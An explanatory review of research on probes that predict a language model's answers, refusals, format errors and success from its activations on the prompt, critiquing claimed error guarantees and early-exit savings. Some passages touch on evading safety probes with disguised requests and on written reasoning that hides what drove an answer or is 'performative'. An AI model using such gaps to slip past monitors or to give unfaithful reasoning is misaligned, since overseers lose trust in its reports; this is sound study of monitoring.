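# Predicting a language model's behavior from its activations on the prompt

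## How a probe predicts behavior from the prompt

Simple classifiers can often predict how a large language model will respond to a prompt before it writes any of the response. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained such classifiers on the activations that a model computes while it processes the prompt. The classifiers predicted refusals, formatting mistakes and the answer that the model would reach after written reasoning.

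Ashok and May, both at the University of Southern California, released the paper in February 2025, revised it that September, and presented it the same year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The February abstract is mostly about reducing the computation needed to generate text, which the method cut by 65% on average across 27 datasets. In the conference abstract, they put unwanted behavior first and report a warning system that reduced jailbreaking (users getting a model to break its own rules) by 91%.

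### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of those tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a response of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The list that one layer computes for one token is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model used in most of the paper's experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

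A hidden state in such a model depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is therefore the first that can reflect the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its response from this hidden state, so finding information about that token there would be unsurprising. Ashok and May asked whether the hidden state also carries information about what appears much later in the response.

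The running example is a multiple-choice question about whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or break it down. The prompt asks for a written explanation before the answer. This is called a chain of thought, and models often answer better with it. Llama begins with the word "Osteoclasts", which fits either option, then explains that the cells break down bone, and finally picks option B. The experiment tests whether a classifier can predict that choice at the end of the prompt, before Llama writes anything.

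The classifier is a probe: a small model that researchers train to read some property from hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. For two possible behaviors, with hidden state $h$, weights $w$ and constant $b$, the probability of one of them is

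$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and the other has probability $1 - p$. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Since a linear probe can do so little computation of its own, its success on new prompts is evidence that the hidden state already contained the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. It is not evidence that the language model uses that information.

### Earlier work

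Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in the mid-2010s to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. They attached a separate probe to each layer of image classifiers and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

Earlier work also predicted something about a response before it existed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they could answer it correctly. The estimates were good on questions like those in training. They partly generalized to other tasks, but the probabilities were less reliable there.

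In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states over each statement. The statements included some that the model had generated. This method requires the text to exist already, and someone has to decide whether each generated statement is true.

Ashok and May avoid both requirements. Their probes use hidden states from the prompt alone, and they chose behaviors that a program can check in the finished text. They describe their work as the first to predict a range of behaviors before the model produces any output, though Kadavath and colleagues had already predicted one property, correctness, from the question.

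### Training the probe

Ashok and May first run the language model on many prompts from a dataset, using at most 50,000 for training and validation combined, and let it finish every response. A program then labels each response. The label records which option the model chose in a multiple-choice task, whether it refused a request it might turn down, or whether it followed a formatting instruction, such as using exactly three bullet points. Each dataset has its own prompt, written so that the model formats its output in a way the program can parse. Ashok and May also reduce every multiple-choice question to two options, the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one, so that all the datasets have the same set of labels.

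These labels record what the model did, whether or not it was right. If Llama wrongly picks option A, a probe that predicted A is still correct. The paper therefore measures success by consistency, the share of the probe's predictions that match what the model then does.

For each prompt they also store the hidden state that layer 18 outputs at the last token, which in the osteoclast example is the colon after "Explanation". They then train a linear probe on the hidden states and the labels. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough for high consistency on separate test data.

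The paper's comparisons give some support to its choice of layer and token. Probes on early layers did poorly. Whether middle or late layers did better depended on the task and dataset, so layer 18 is a workable default, though other layers would sometimes have done better. Token position made a large difference on Cosmos QA, a reading-comprehension dataset. Probes that used tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Consistency rose slowly along the question and then jumped at the final tokens. One likely reason is that the answer options come last in the prompt, so there is no "A" or "B" to predict until they appear.

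### When to predict and when to defer

Probes beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets, but the margins varied widely. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the probe correctly predicted the model's eventual answer 88% of the time, but on several other datasets it did much worse. Always using the probe's prediction would therefore introduce many errors, so Ashok and May have it predict only when its confidence is high. Otherwise it defers, meaning it makes no prediction and the model generates its response as usual.

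A probe's confidence is the probability that it assigns to its favored label. To decide how much is enough, they set aside validation data that played no part in training, and look for the lowest threshold $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{number of validation cases with confidence} \ge q \text{ and a correct prediction}}{\text{number of validation cases with confidence} \ge q} \ge \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target accuracy, 0.9 in the main experiments. If no threshold reaches the target, the probe defers on every input.

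Take 12 validation cases. The probe is right on nine of them with confidence of 0.78 or more, wrong on two with confidence 0.75 and 0.70, and right on the last with confidence 0.60. Using the observed confidences as candidate thresholds gives these results:

| Threshold | Predictions made | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.70 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
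| 0.78 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The lowest threshold that reaches an accuracy of 0.9 is 0.75. At that threshold, the probe predicts on 10 of the 12 cases, a coverage of 83%. On a new prompt, it predicts if its confidence is 0.80 and defers if its confidence is 0.72. A stricter threshold does not always raise accuracy. Moving from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers it slightly because the probe no longer predicts on a case it had gotten right.

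Actual coverage was usually lower than in this example. On the multiple-choice datasets, the probes were confident on an average of 37% of the test questions. When a probe is confident, the system can stop there and return the predicted answer (an early exit) or raise a warning before the model responds.

### Is the error rate guaranteed?

Ashok and May call this procedure conformal prediction. They write in the February version that their probes predict only when there is "a provable guarantee on the estimation error", and they also claim "provable bounds" in the conference abstract. The theorem they quote in the February version is correct, but it does not apply to the threshold rule above.

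Conformal prediction is a family of methods for attaching a reliable error rate to the output of almost any classifier. Its usual output is a set of labels, which may contain one label, several or none. The standard recipe gives each of $n$ validation cases a score, equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label, so that bad predictions score high. It then sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as a cutoff. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. The theorem is that

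$$P(\text{the set contains the true label}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept. The proof requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the validation cases, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank, which determines its probability of falling at or below the cutoff.

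For the 12 cases and an error rate of 0.1, the position is 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, which rounds up to 12, so the cutoff is the highest score. That score is 0.75, from the case where the probe was wrong with confidence 0.75 and gave the true label a probability of 0.25. The set for a new prompt includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25, so it contains one label if the probe's confidence is above 0.75 and both otherwise.

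A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so every error must fall on a set with one label. Suppose the method runs on 100 prompts and returns one label for 60 of them and both labels for the other 40. A 10% error rate allows ten errors, which would leave the single-label sets right only 50 times out of 60, or 83%. The theorem would still hold, because 90 of the 100 sets would contain the correct label. Anyone who acts on the probe's confident predictions needs to know how accurate those predictions are, but the theorem does not guarantee that 90% of them are right.

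The February version also uses $\alpha$ in both senses, as an error rate in the theorem and as the target accuracy in the threshold rule. With the experiments' value of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the set contains the true label at least 10% of the time. Ashok and May try to connect the two senses by arguing that when $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a set can hold at most one label, since two labels cannot both have a probability above 0.5. This holds only if the cutoff score is below 0.5, but the cutoff depends on how well the probe did on the validation data and can be higher if the probe is poor.

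The threshold rule ensures an accuracy of at least 0.9 on the validation cases that pass the threshold, but this is probably an optimistic estimate of accuracy on new cases. If only ten validation cases pass, a probe that is right on 80% of such cases in the long run would still get nine or more right about 38% of the time. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest one that meets the target also favors thresholds that met it by luck. Some test results did fall short of the target. In a task where the model had to produce JSON, a structured data format, consistency on confident predictions was as low as 84% on one dataset. That shortfall could be due to chance in a small group of test cases or to a threshold that met the target by luck in validation.

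A valid guarantee for selective prediction, where the system answers only some inputs, would instead be that the confident predictions have a long-run accuracy of at least 0.9, with high probability (say 90%) over the choice of validation data. Learn Then Test, introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2021, can supply this. It runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold and accepts the threshold only if validation results this good would be rare when the true accuracy above it was 0.9 or worse. It also corrects for the number of thresholds tried. The guarantee holds even if accuracy sometimes dips as the threshold rises, since every threshold has to pass its own test. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn Then Test to set thresholds for probes on language models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

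The threshold of 0.75 in the example would fail badly. A probe with a true accuracy of exactly 0.9 gets at least nine out of ten predictions right about 74% of the time, so that result is very little evidence that the true accuracy is above 0.9. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, the probe would have to make 22 confident predictions without an error before the chance of a probe with 0.9 accuracy doing as well fell below 10%.

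The difference shrinks with more data. With 1,000 confident validation cases, the same test allows 87 errors and the paper's rule allows 100. With 40 cases, the test allows one error and the rule allows four. The missing guarantee is therefore a minor problem for a probe that is often confident and has a large validation set, but a more serious one for a probe that is confident on only a few percent of inputs.

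The conformal theorem and Learn Then Test both assume that new cases come from the same source as the validation cases, and more validation data doesn't remove that assumption. A threshold set on science questions has no guaranteed accuracy on legal ones. The guarantee is also lost if people begin writing prompts specifically to get past the probe, or if the developer retrains the language model, which can change both its hidden states and its behavior. Ashok and May tested probes on datasets not used for training or validation. Those tests can show how well a probe transferred to those particular datasets, but neither theorem extends the result to others.

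## Predicting the answer before the reasoning, and stopping early

The first sentence of Llama's explanation of the osteoclast question reveals that it will choose option B, so a reader could skip the rest. With a reliable probe on the prompt's activations, a system that needs only the answer could skip the whole explanation.

### The early-exit experiments

Ashok and May tested this on multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis, topic identification, toxicity detection and fact checking. In every task, Llama had to write an explanation and then choose a label. The abstract reports 27 datasets, but the February version describes only 26. Eight contain multiple-choice questions, and ten of the other 18 are for sentiment analysis. Ashok and May measured the results on each dataset's full test set.

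They simplified the other tasks much as they had cut the multiple-choice questions to two options. Llama had to decide whether a review or tweet was positive, whether a comment was toxic, or whether the evidence supported a claim. Only the three topic datasets kept more than two labels, with four topics each, so a random guess would be right half the time on the other 23 datasets.

The results use two measures. Accuracy loss is the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought minus the accuracy of the system with early exit, so a negative loss means that early exit improved accuracy. Unlike consistency, accuracy here means agreement with the correct label. The saving counts forward passes, the runs of the model that each produce one token:

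$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{forward passes with early exit}}{\text{forward passes without it}}$$

Suppose Llama would write 50 tokens for each of ten prompts, and the probe is confident on six of the prompts. The system then needs one pass for each of those six and 50 for each of the other four. That is 206 passes instead of 500, or 59% fewer.

The average saving was 65%, and the smallest on any dataset was 4.7%. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 1.34 points. On 14 datasets, early exit did not reduce accuracy, and the average saving was 63%.

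The saving was probably uneven across tasks. Coverage averaged 37% on the multiple-choice datasets, so stopping early would have saved about 37% of forward passes there if responses within each dataset were similar in length. The saving on the other 18 datasets would have to be about 77% for the overall average to be 65%. Most of the benefit would then come from tasks like judging whether a film review is positive.

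Ashok and May also tested probes on unseen datasets. For multiple choice and sentiment, they trained a probe and set its threshold on all the datasets but one, then tested it on the one left out. The average saving rose to 81%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the saving was 68% and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

A system saves more when its probe passes the confidence threshold more often, even if its predictions are no better. The higher saving on unfamiliar data may therefore come from a threshold that was chosen on other datasets and is too low for the new one. The larger accuracy loss fits that explanation. The two averages also cover different mixes of tasks, so part of the difference may come from the easier sentiment datasets.

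### Why accuracy can rise

An early exit changes the final answer only when the probe's answer differs from the one Llama would have reached by reasoning. With two options, one of those answers must be right, so the exit either corrects a mistake Llama would have made or replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Suppose the probe is confident on 600 of 1,000 questions and matches Llama's eventual answer on 540 of those, a consistency of 90%. Early exit then changes only the other 60 answers. If Llama would have been wrong on 35 of them, early exit corrects those 35 and makes 25 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. If Llama would have been wrong on only ten, accuracy falls by four points. The largest possible fall is six points, which happens if Llama would have been right on all 60.

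On most datasets, Ashok and May found a positive correlation between the probe's consistency and Llama's accuracy, meaning that the probe mispredicts Llama's answer more often on questions that Llama gets wrong. Those questions may be close calls, where small differences in the explanation can change the answer. The correlation explains why the losses are small, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. On a two-option task, early exit raises accuracy only if Llama is wrong on more than half of the questions where it and the probe disagree. If Llama were wrong on 20% of all questions and 40% of those disagreements, the correlation would be positive, but early exit would still lower accuracy.

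### What makes the answer easier to predict

Larger models were more predictable. Ashok and May compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found higher consistency in the larger ones at several layers. They suggest that a more powerful model encodes the information in a form that is easier for a probe to read. Another possible reason is that the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, twice as many as the 8-billion one, so its probe has more inputs. A larger model also answers more questions correctly, which could make its choices more regular.

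Ashok and May also found the effect outside Llama, in Mistral 7B and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model.

Response length was only weakly related to consistency, although Ashok and May conclude that probes struggle with prompts that lead to long responses. The correlation was −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. For prompt length, it was close to zero. These experiments are also a weak test of long reasoning, because the sample explanation in the MMLU prompt, which shows Llama what to write, is one sentence long.

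On Cosmos QA, probes on early tokens had near-chance accuracy but were slightly more confident than probes on later tokens, so a system that exited partway through the question would make many confident errors. In another check, raising the target accuracy had no effect at first, but beyond a certain point consistency improved and coverage fell toward zero.

### Did these tasks need reasoning?

In the February version, Ashok and May leave out two comparisons that would make the 65% saving easier to interpret. The first is with Llama answering directly, without an explanation. A direct answer takes only a few tokens, so it would save most of the forward passes on every prompt. If direct answers were as accurate as chain of thought on, say, movie reviews, the simplest way to save computation would be to stop asking for explanations, and the probe's saving would mainly show that explanations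 were unnecessary for the task.

A fair comparison would also include a system that accepts Llama's direct answer when Llama assigns it a high probability and asks for an explanation otherwise. The probe would have to beat that system to justify collecting thousands of complete responses and training on them.

The second missing comparison is with an ordinary text classifier trained to predict Llama's answers from the words of the prompt. If it did as well as the probe, there would be little reason to read the hidden states. This is a serious concern for sentiment and topic, where the words usually indicate the answer. It is less serious for science questions with the options in random order, because a small classifier would need scientific knowledge to predict the answer. The probe's 88% consistency on ARC is therefore better evidence than its sentiment and topic results that Llama has already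 computed something about the answer, even though stopping early probably saved more on those easier tasks.

Llama may also have seen some of the questions in training. Many of the datasets are older than Llama 3, and a memorized answer needs no reasoning. Ashok and May reply that the results are also strong on data that was not in the training set. They give MMLU's test questions as an example because Meta uses them as an official benchmark. That makes it less likely that the questions leaked into the training data, but doesn't rule it out.

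### Predicting other features of a response

A few days before Ashok and May released their paper, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported similar experiments on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. Their probes were small neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns than linear probes. The probes used hidden states on the prompt to predict the length of the response, the number of steps in a math solution, which of four animals a story would feature, and the answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question after an explanation. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model would judge a statement correctly.

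The classification probes all beat random guessing. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones for models trained to follow instructions, and more weakly for base models, which lack that training. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others, though with lower accuracy, for example when trained on grade-school math and tested on competition math. The probes predicted correct answers better than chance, which is at odds with Ashok and May's near-chance result on wrong ones.

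Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response whenever a probe can predict a property of the response with non-trivial accuracy. This is a weak criterion for planning, because anyone can predict from the request alone that a request for an essay will usually get a longer response than a request for a synonym. The predictions show that the prompt's hidden states contain information about the response, but not whether that information is a plan or a description of the task.

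They also describe planning as strong at the start of a response, weaker in the middle and strong again near the end, because probe accuracy followed that pattern. But they used probes from earlier in the study at successive points in the response. If those probes were trained only on prompts, accuracy may have dipped partly because the model represents the same information differently in the middle of a response.

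Like Ashok and May, Dong and colleagues claim to be first, in their case to formally define response planning and give a framework for it. Their work is earlier, and their six properties already include an answer given after reasoning, so they have the better claim to the general finding. Ashok and May mainly add a system that acts on confident predictions.

### Longer reasoning and harder questions

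Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, can write thousands of tokens, so stopping early could save much more. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. They estimated the final answer at successive points in the reasoning by three methods:

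- An attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states so far and predicts the answer from it. Training sets the weights.
- Forced answering, which cuts off the reasoning and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text so far and reports an answer only if the reasoning seems to have reached one.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easier questions performative, because the model keeps deliberating in writing when its answer can already be read from its activations.

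They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model.

Even on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in only 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. In the rest, the model reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realization more than twice as often per step as in those 215. In one of these, on a question about Python 3, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The model then brought up the difference between the versions, and both its answer and the probe's prediction changed. A system that stopped at 90% confidence would have returned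 the wrong answer.

With a threshold of 95%, early exit on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. The abstract reports "similar accuracy" with savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on the threshold.

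Linear probes had near-chance accuracy in these experiments. This doesn't contradict Ashok and May's results, because their probe always reads the last token of the prompt, just after the options. Boppana and colleagues needed a probe that works at any point in a long text, and the hidden state of an arbitrary token may contain little about the answer.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, come closer to the missing comparison with direct answers. They studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, with articles about each event in the prompt. They made the model answer immediately by closing its reasoning section before it had written anything. This immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from other news sources. Since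 the answers were open-ended, random guessing would almost never produce a match.

Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on the test questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it just 4% of the time and led back to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues also divided the questions into thirds, according to how widely the model spread its probability over different immediate answers:

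| Spread of immediate answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They then trained a simple classifier on this spread and related measures to decide when the model should skip its reasoning. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so a large saving from early exit doesn't by itself show that reading hidden states is useful. The model still changed its answer on at least a third of the test questions. The abstract's phrase "largely fixed before reasoning" is too strong for the set with 56% agreement.

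### Does the early answer cause the final one?

For early exit, a probe only has to predict correctly. But a probe can't show whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer, because the model may not use the information the probe reads, or may work out the same answer again later.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this directly, using rhymes. They first checked how far ahead linear probes could predict the tokens that three language models would write when continuing random passages of ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. This is compatible with Ashok and May's results, because picking one token out of more than 100,000 is much harder than choosing between two options in the prompt. But it does suggest that whether hidden states contain information about distant text depends on the task.

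In rhyming couplets, probes could often predict the second line's final word from the hidden state at the line break, before the model began that line. Ma and Rui then replaced this hidden state with one from another prompt. For example, if the first line ended in "doom", they inserted the hidden state from a version ending in "dread" and checked whether the next line rhymed with "dread".

Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even though probes could detect the rhyme there. Those models changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the rhyme word itself, so they were apparently using information from that word while writing. Ma and Rui found the same pattern with steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state to push the model toward a chosen rhyme. The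 replacement tests used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

A similar experiment on the osteoclast question would push the hidden state at the end of the prompt toward option A. If Llama then wrote that osteoclasts deposit bone and chose A, the early state would have influenced the answer through the explanation. If it wrote that they break down bone but still chose A, the influence would have bypassed the explanation. If it wrote that they break down bone and chose B, the model would not have depended on the information that was changed. Ashok and May's probes give the same prediction in all three cases. Boppana et al. and Sarfati et al. compare early answers with final ones, which doesn't distinguish these cases either.

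The same problem arises later in a response. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes information about the final answer from a sign that the model is about to write it. It cautions against using a probe trained on a single target to infer how a model reasons.

Sarfati and colleagues found more direct evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. They removed individual news articles from the prompts of a smaller forecasting model. In 460 cases this changed the probability of a forecast by more than five points, but in 107 of them the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs. Such omissions were much rarer when the researchers added false articles. The model adopted and cited the false articles on 81% of questions, and was influenced without mentioning them on only 12 of 489.

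The reasoning text can also carry information that the prompt and answer lack. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to read a complete response and forecast how often the original model would repeat its answer, and how the answer would change without parts of the prompt. Removing the reasoning and leaving only the prompt and answer made the forecasts less accurate.

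## Predicting refusals, format errors, confidence and wrong answers

Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether Llama would refuse a request, break a formatting instruction or answer with low confidence. They used the same method as for multiple-choice answers.

### Refusals

Two of the datasets, SelfAware and KnownUnknown, mix ordinary questions with ones that nobody can answer, such as questions about the distant future. Llama's prompt included a few worked examples and instructions to reason about the question first, then answer it or decline if it seemed unanswerable. The third dataset, WildJailbreak, contains openly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless ones. Here Llama's instructions were to comply unless the request was malicious. In all three datasets, the label was whether Llama declined.

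The probe made confident predictions on over 15% of KnownUnknown, 44% of SelfAware and 83% of WildJailbreak. Their consistency was above 90% on every dataset. Llama is unlikely to have memorized WildJailbreak, which became public only after the first Llama 3 models came out.

Coverage on WildJailbreak may be high partly because the task is easier. A model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, so the probe doesn't have to predict far ahead. On the other two datasets, Llama had to write its reasoning before it declined, so those results are better evidence that the probe can predict far ahead. Even there, the probe may only have detected that a question was unanswerable, which is more a property of the question than of Llama.

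### Format errors

In the format experiments, the probe predicted whether Llama would break the required format. The questions came from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and TriviaQA, three large question-answering datasets. One prompt required exactly three numbered bullet points, and the other required JSON with set fields, including a short answer and a list of entities.

JSON errors were harder to predict than bullet-point errors. The JSON probe was confident enough to make a prediction on over 8% of inputs in two datasets and on none in the third. Its consistency was as low as 84%, below the 90% target. Ashok and May don't explain the difference, but bullet-point errors may depend mostly on the question, since an answer like a single name is hard to split into three points. A missing JSON bracket may be an error the model makes partway through its answer.

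Consistency is hard to interpret without knowing how often Llama broke the format. If it did so on 80 of 1,000 questions, a probe that always predicted success with high confidence would have 92% consistency and full coverage, but would never give a warning. Ashok and May describe balancing the two labels in the toxicity datasets, but describe no such step for refusals or format errors. Anyone relying on the warnings would need to know what share of failures they catch and what share of warnings are correct.

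### Confidence

Ashok and May measured confidence in two ways on the same three datasets. In one experiment, the prompt told Llama to mark its own answer as confident or unsure, and the probe predicted which it would choose. The other experiment used perplexity, which is low when a model assigned high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. For a response of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

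$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T)^{-1/T}$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a perplexity of about 1.16. If the last probability were 0.1, the perplexity would be about 2.40.

Ashok and May labeled the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity as high confidence and the quarter with the highest as low confidence, and discarded the middle half. The two labels were therefore equally common, so always predicting the same one would be right half the time. But discarding the borderline cases also made the task easier. A probe in real use would encounter those cases, and a threshold set without them doesn't control the probe's errors on them.

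Even so, this was the hardest of the three behaviors to predict. The probes were typically confident on only about 4% of test cases and deferred on the others. Ashok and May argue that a warning system is still feasible because consistency remained high when the probes didn't defer. Such a system would cover only a few clear cases, and it wouldn't necessarily detect mistakes, since a model can assign high probabilities to every word of a false answer.

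### The 91% reduction in jailbreaking

The 91% reduction that Ashok and May report in the conference abstract means that about one in eleven jailbreaks that would have succeeded without the warning system still did. The abstract doesn't give the success rate before or after, so it could have fallen from 50% to 4.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.09%.

The abstract also omits how many harmless requests the system refused. This matters because a system that refuses everything prevents all jailbreaking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are jailbreaks that would succeed, and the system stops 91 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the other 9,900 requests, that is 99 requests, and at 10% it is 990.

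The refusal probe in the February version would not be enough for such a system. It predicts whether Llama will comply, and Llama is supposed to comply with harmless requests. The system should warn about predicted compliance only if the request is malicious, so it must also detect malice, either with another classifier or by training the probe on a label that combines compliance and malice. But a system that could reliably detect malicious requests could refuse them all without predicting what Llama would do. The probe is most useful if it can pick out the requests that Llama would wrongly fulfill and that an ordinary filter would miss. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that safety probes on the last token of the prompt miss many harmful requests when the user disguises them.

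### Wrong answers

Ashok and May also tried to predict whether Llama would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Their probes' accuracy was near chance throughout, even though similar probes could often predict which option Llama would choose. They suggest that linear probes can use only what the model has already encoded well, so they do poorly on properties that the model can't identify without outside knowledge.

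Predicting an error doesn't require knowing the right answer, though errors may be harder to predict when a model is confidently mistaken. A student who has never studied a subject can expect to fail a test on it, and a model's hidden states might likewise differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate from a question whether they could answer it, and Dong and colleagues' probes later predicted correctness better than chance.

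In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) also used linear probes on the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. According to Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, those probes did well on factual questions, where missing knowledge should matter most, but worse on grade-school math, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

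### Predicting success in mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict seven models' success on mathematics and programming problems. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. To obtain the labels, they ran GPT-OSS-20B five times on each problem and the smaller models 50 times. They chose each probe's layer and token by its performance on validation data, considering only the last few tokens before the response.

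They compared the probes with two simpler predictors: the length of the question, and a linear classifier on word counts, weighted so that words found in few problems count for more. The mathematics scores are averages over GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems) and AIME 2025 (a difficult high-school contest).

| Model | Success rate | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC | Length AUROC |
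|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

In this table, success means that a single answer was correct for the Qwen models, and that the most common of five answers was correct for GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted success better than word counts did in every row, but question length did better than the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only general-purpose Qwen model here.

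Lugoloobi and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that single answers are generally easier to predict than majority votes. The probe scored higher on single answers for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.84 against 0.76), nearly the same on both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and much higher on majority votes for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.85 against 0.68).

The probes' advantage over word counts was smaller on programming problems, where a model succeeded if any of five attempts worked. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 for the probes and from 0.64 to 0.86 for word counts. For some models, the two did about equally well. Much of what makes these problems hard may therefore be visible in their wording, perhaps because some types of problem are reliably harder than others.

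### Does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

GPT-OSS-20B solved more mathematics problems as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states scored 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden states still contain the information, but that it has become harder to extract with a linear probe.

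The evidence for that explanation is weak. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved 93.3% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, so it failed only two. If each dataset has equal weight in the average, a third of the score depends on how the probe ranks those two problems. The neural network's scores were also erratic, falling from 0.79 at low effort to 0.67 at medium effort before rising again.

A separate dataset of about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, gives better evidence of the decline. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted the share of attempts that would succeed on each problem, then compared the predicted and actual rankings of the problems using Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship). For GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe's correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Here, though, the neural network did much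 worse than the linear probe, with a correlation of 0.11 at high effort.

Word counts also became less predictive, with their score on the AMC problems falling from 0.42 to 0.25. This suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. Once a model solves nearly every problem, its few remaining failures may be more haphazard and so harder to predict by any method.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

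The AMC dataset also has a difficulty score for each problem, estimated from the results of the secondary-school students who took the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict this score from the same hidden states. The probes predicted how hard students would find a problem better than how often the model would solve it, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates.

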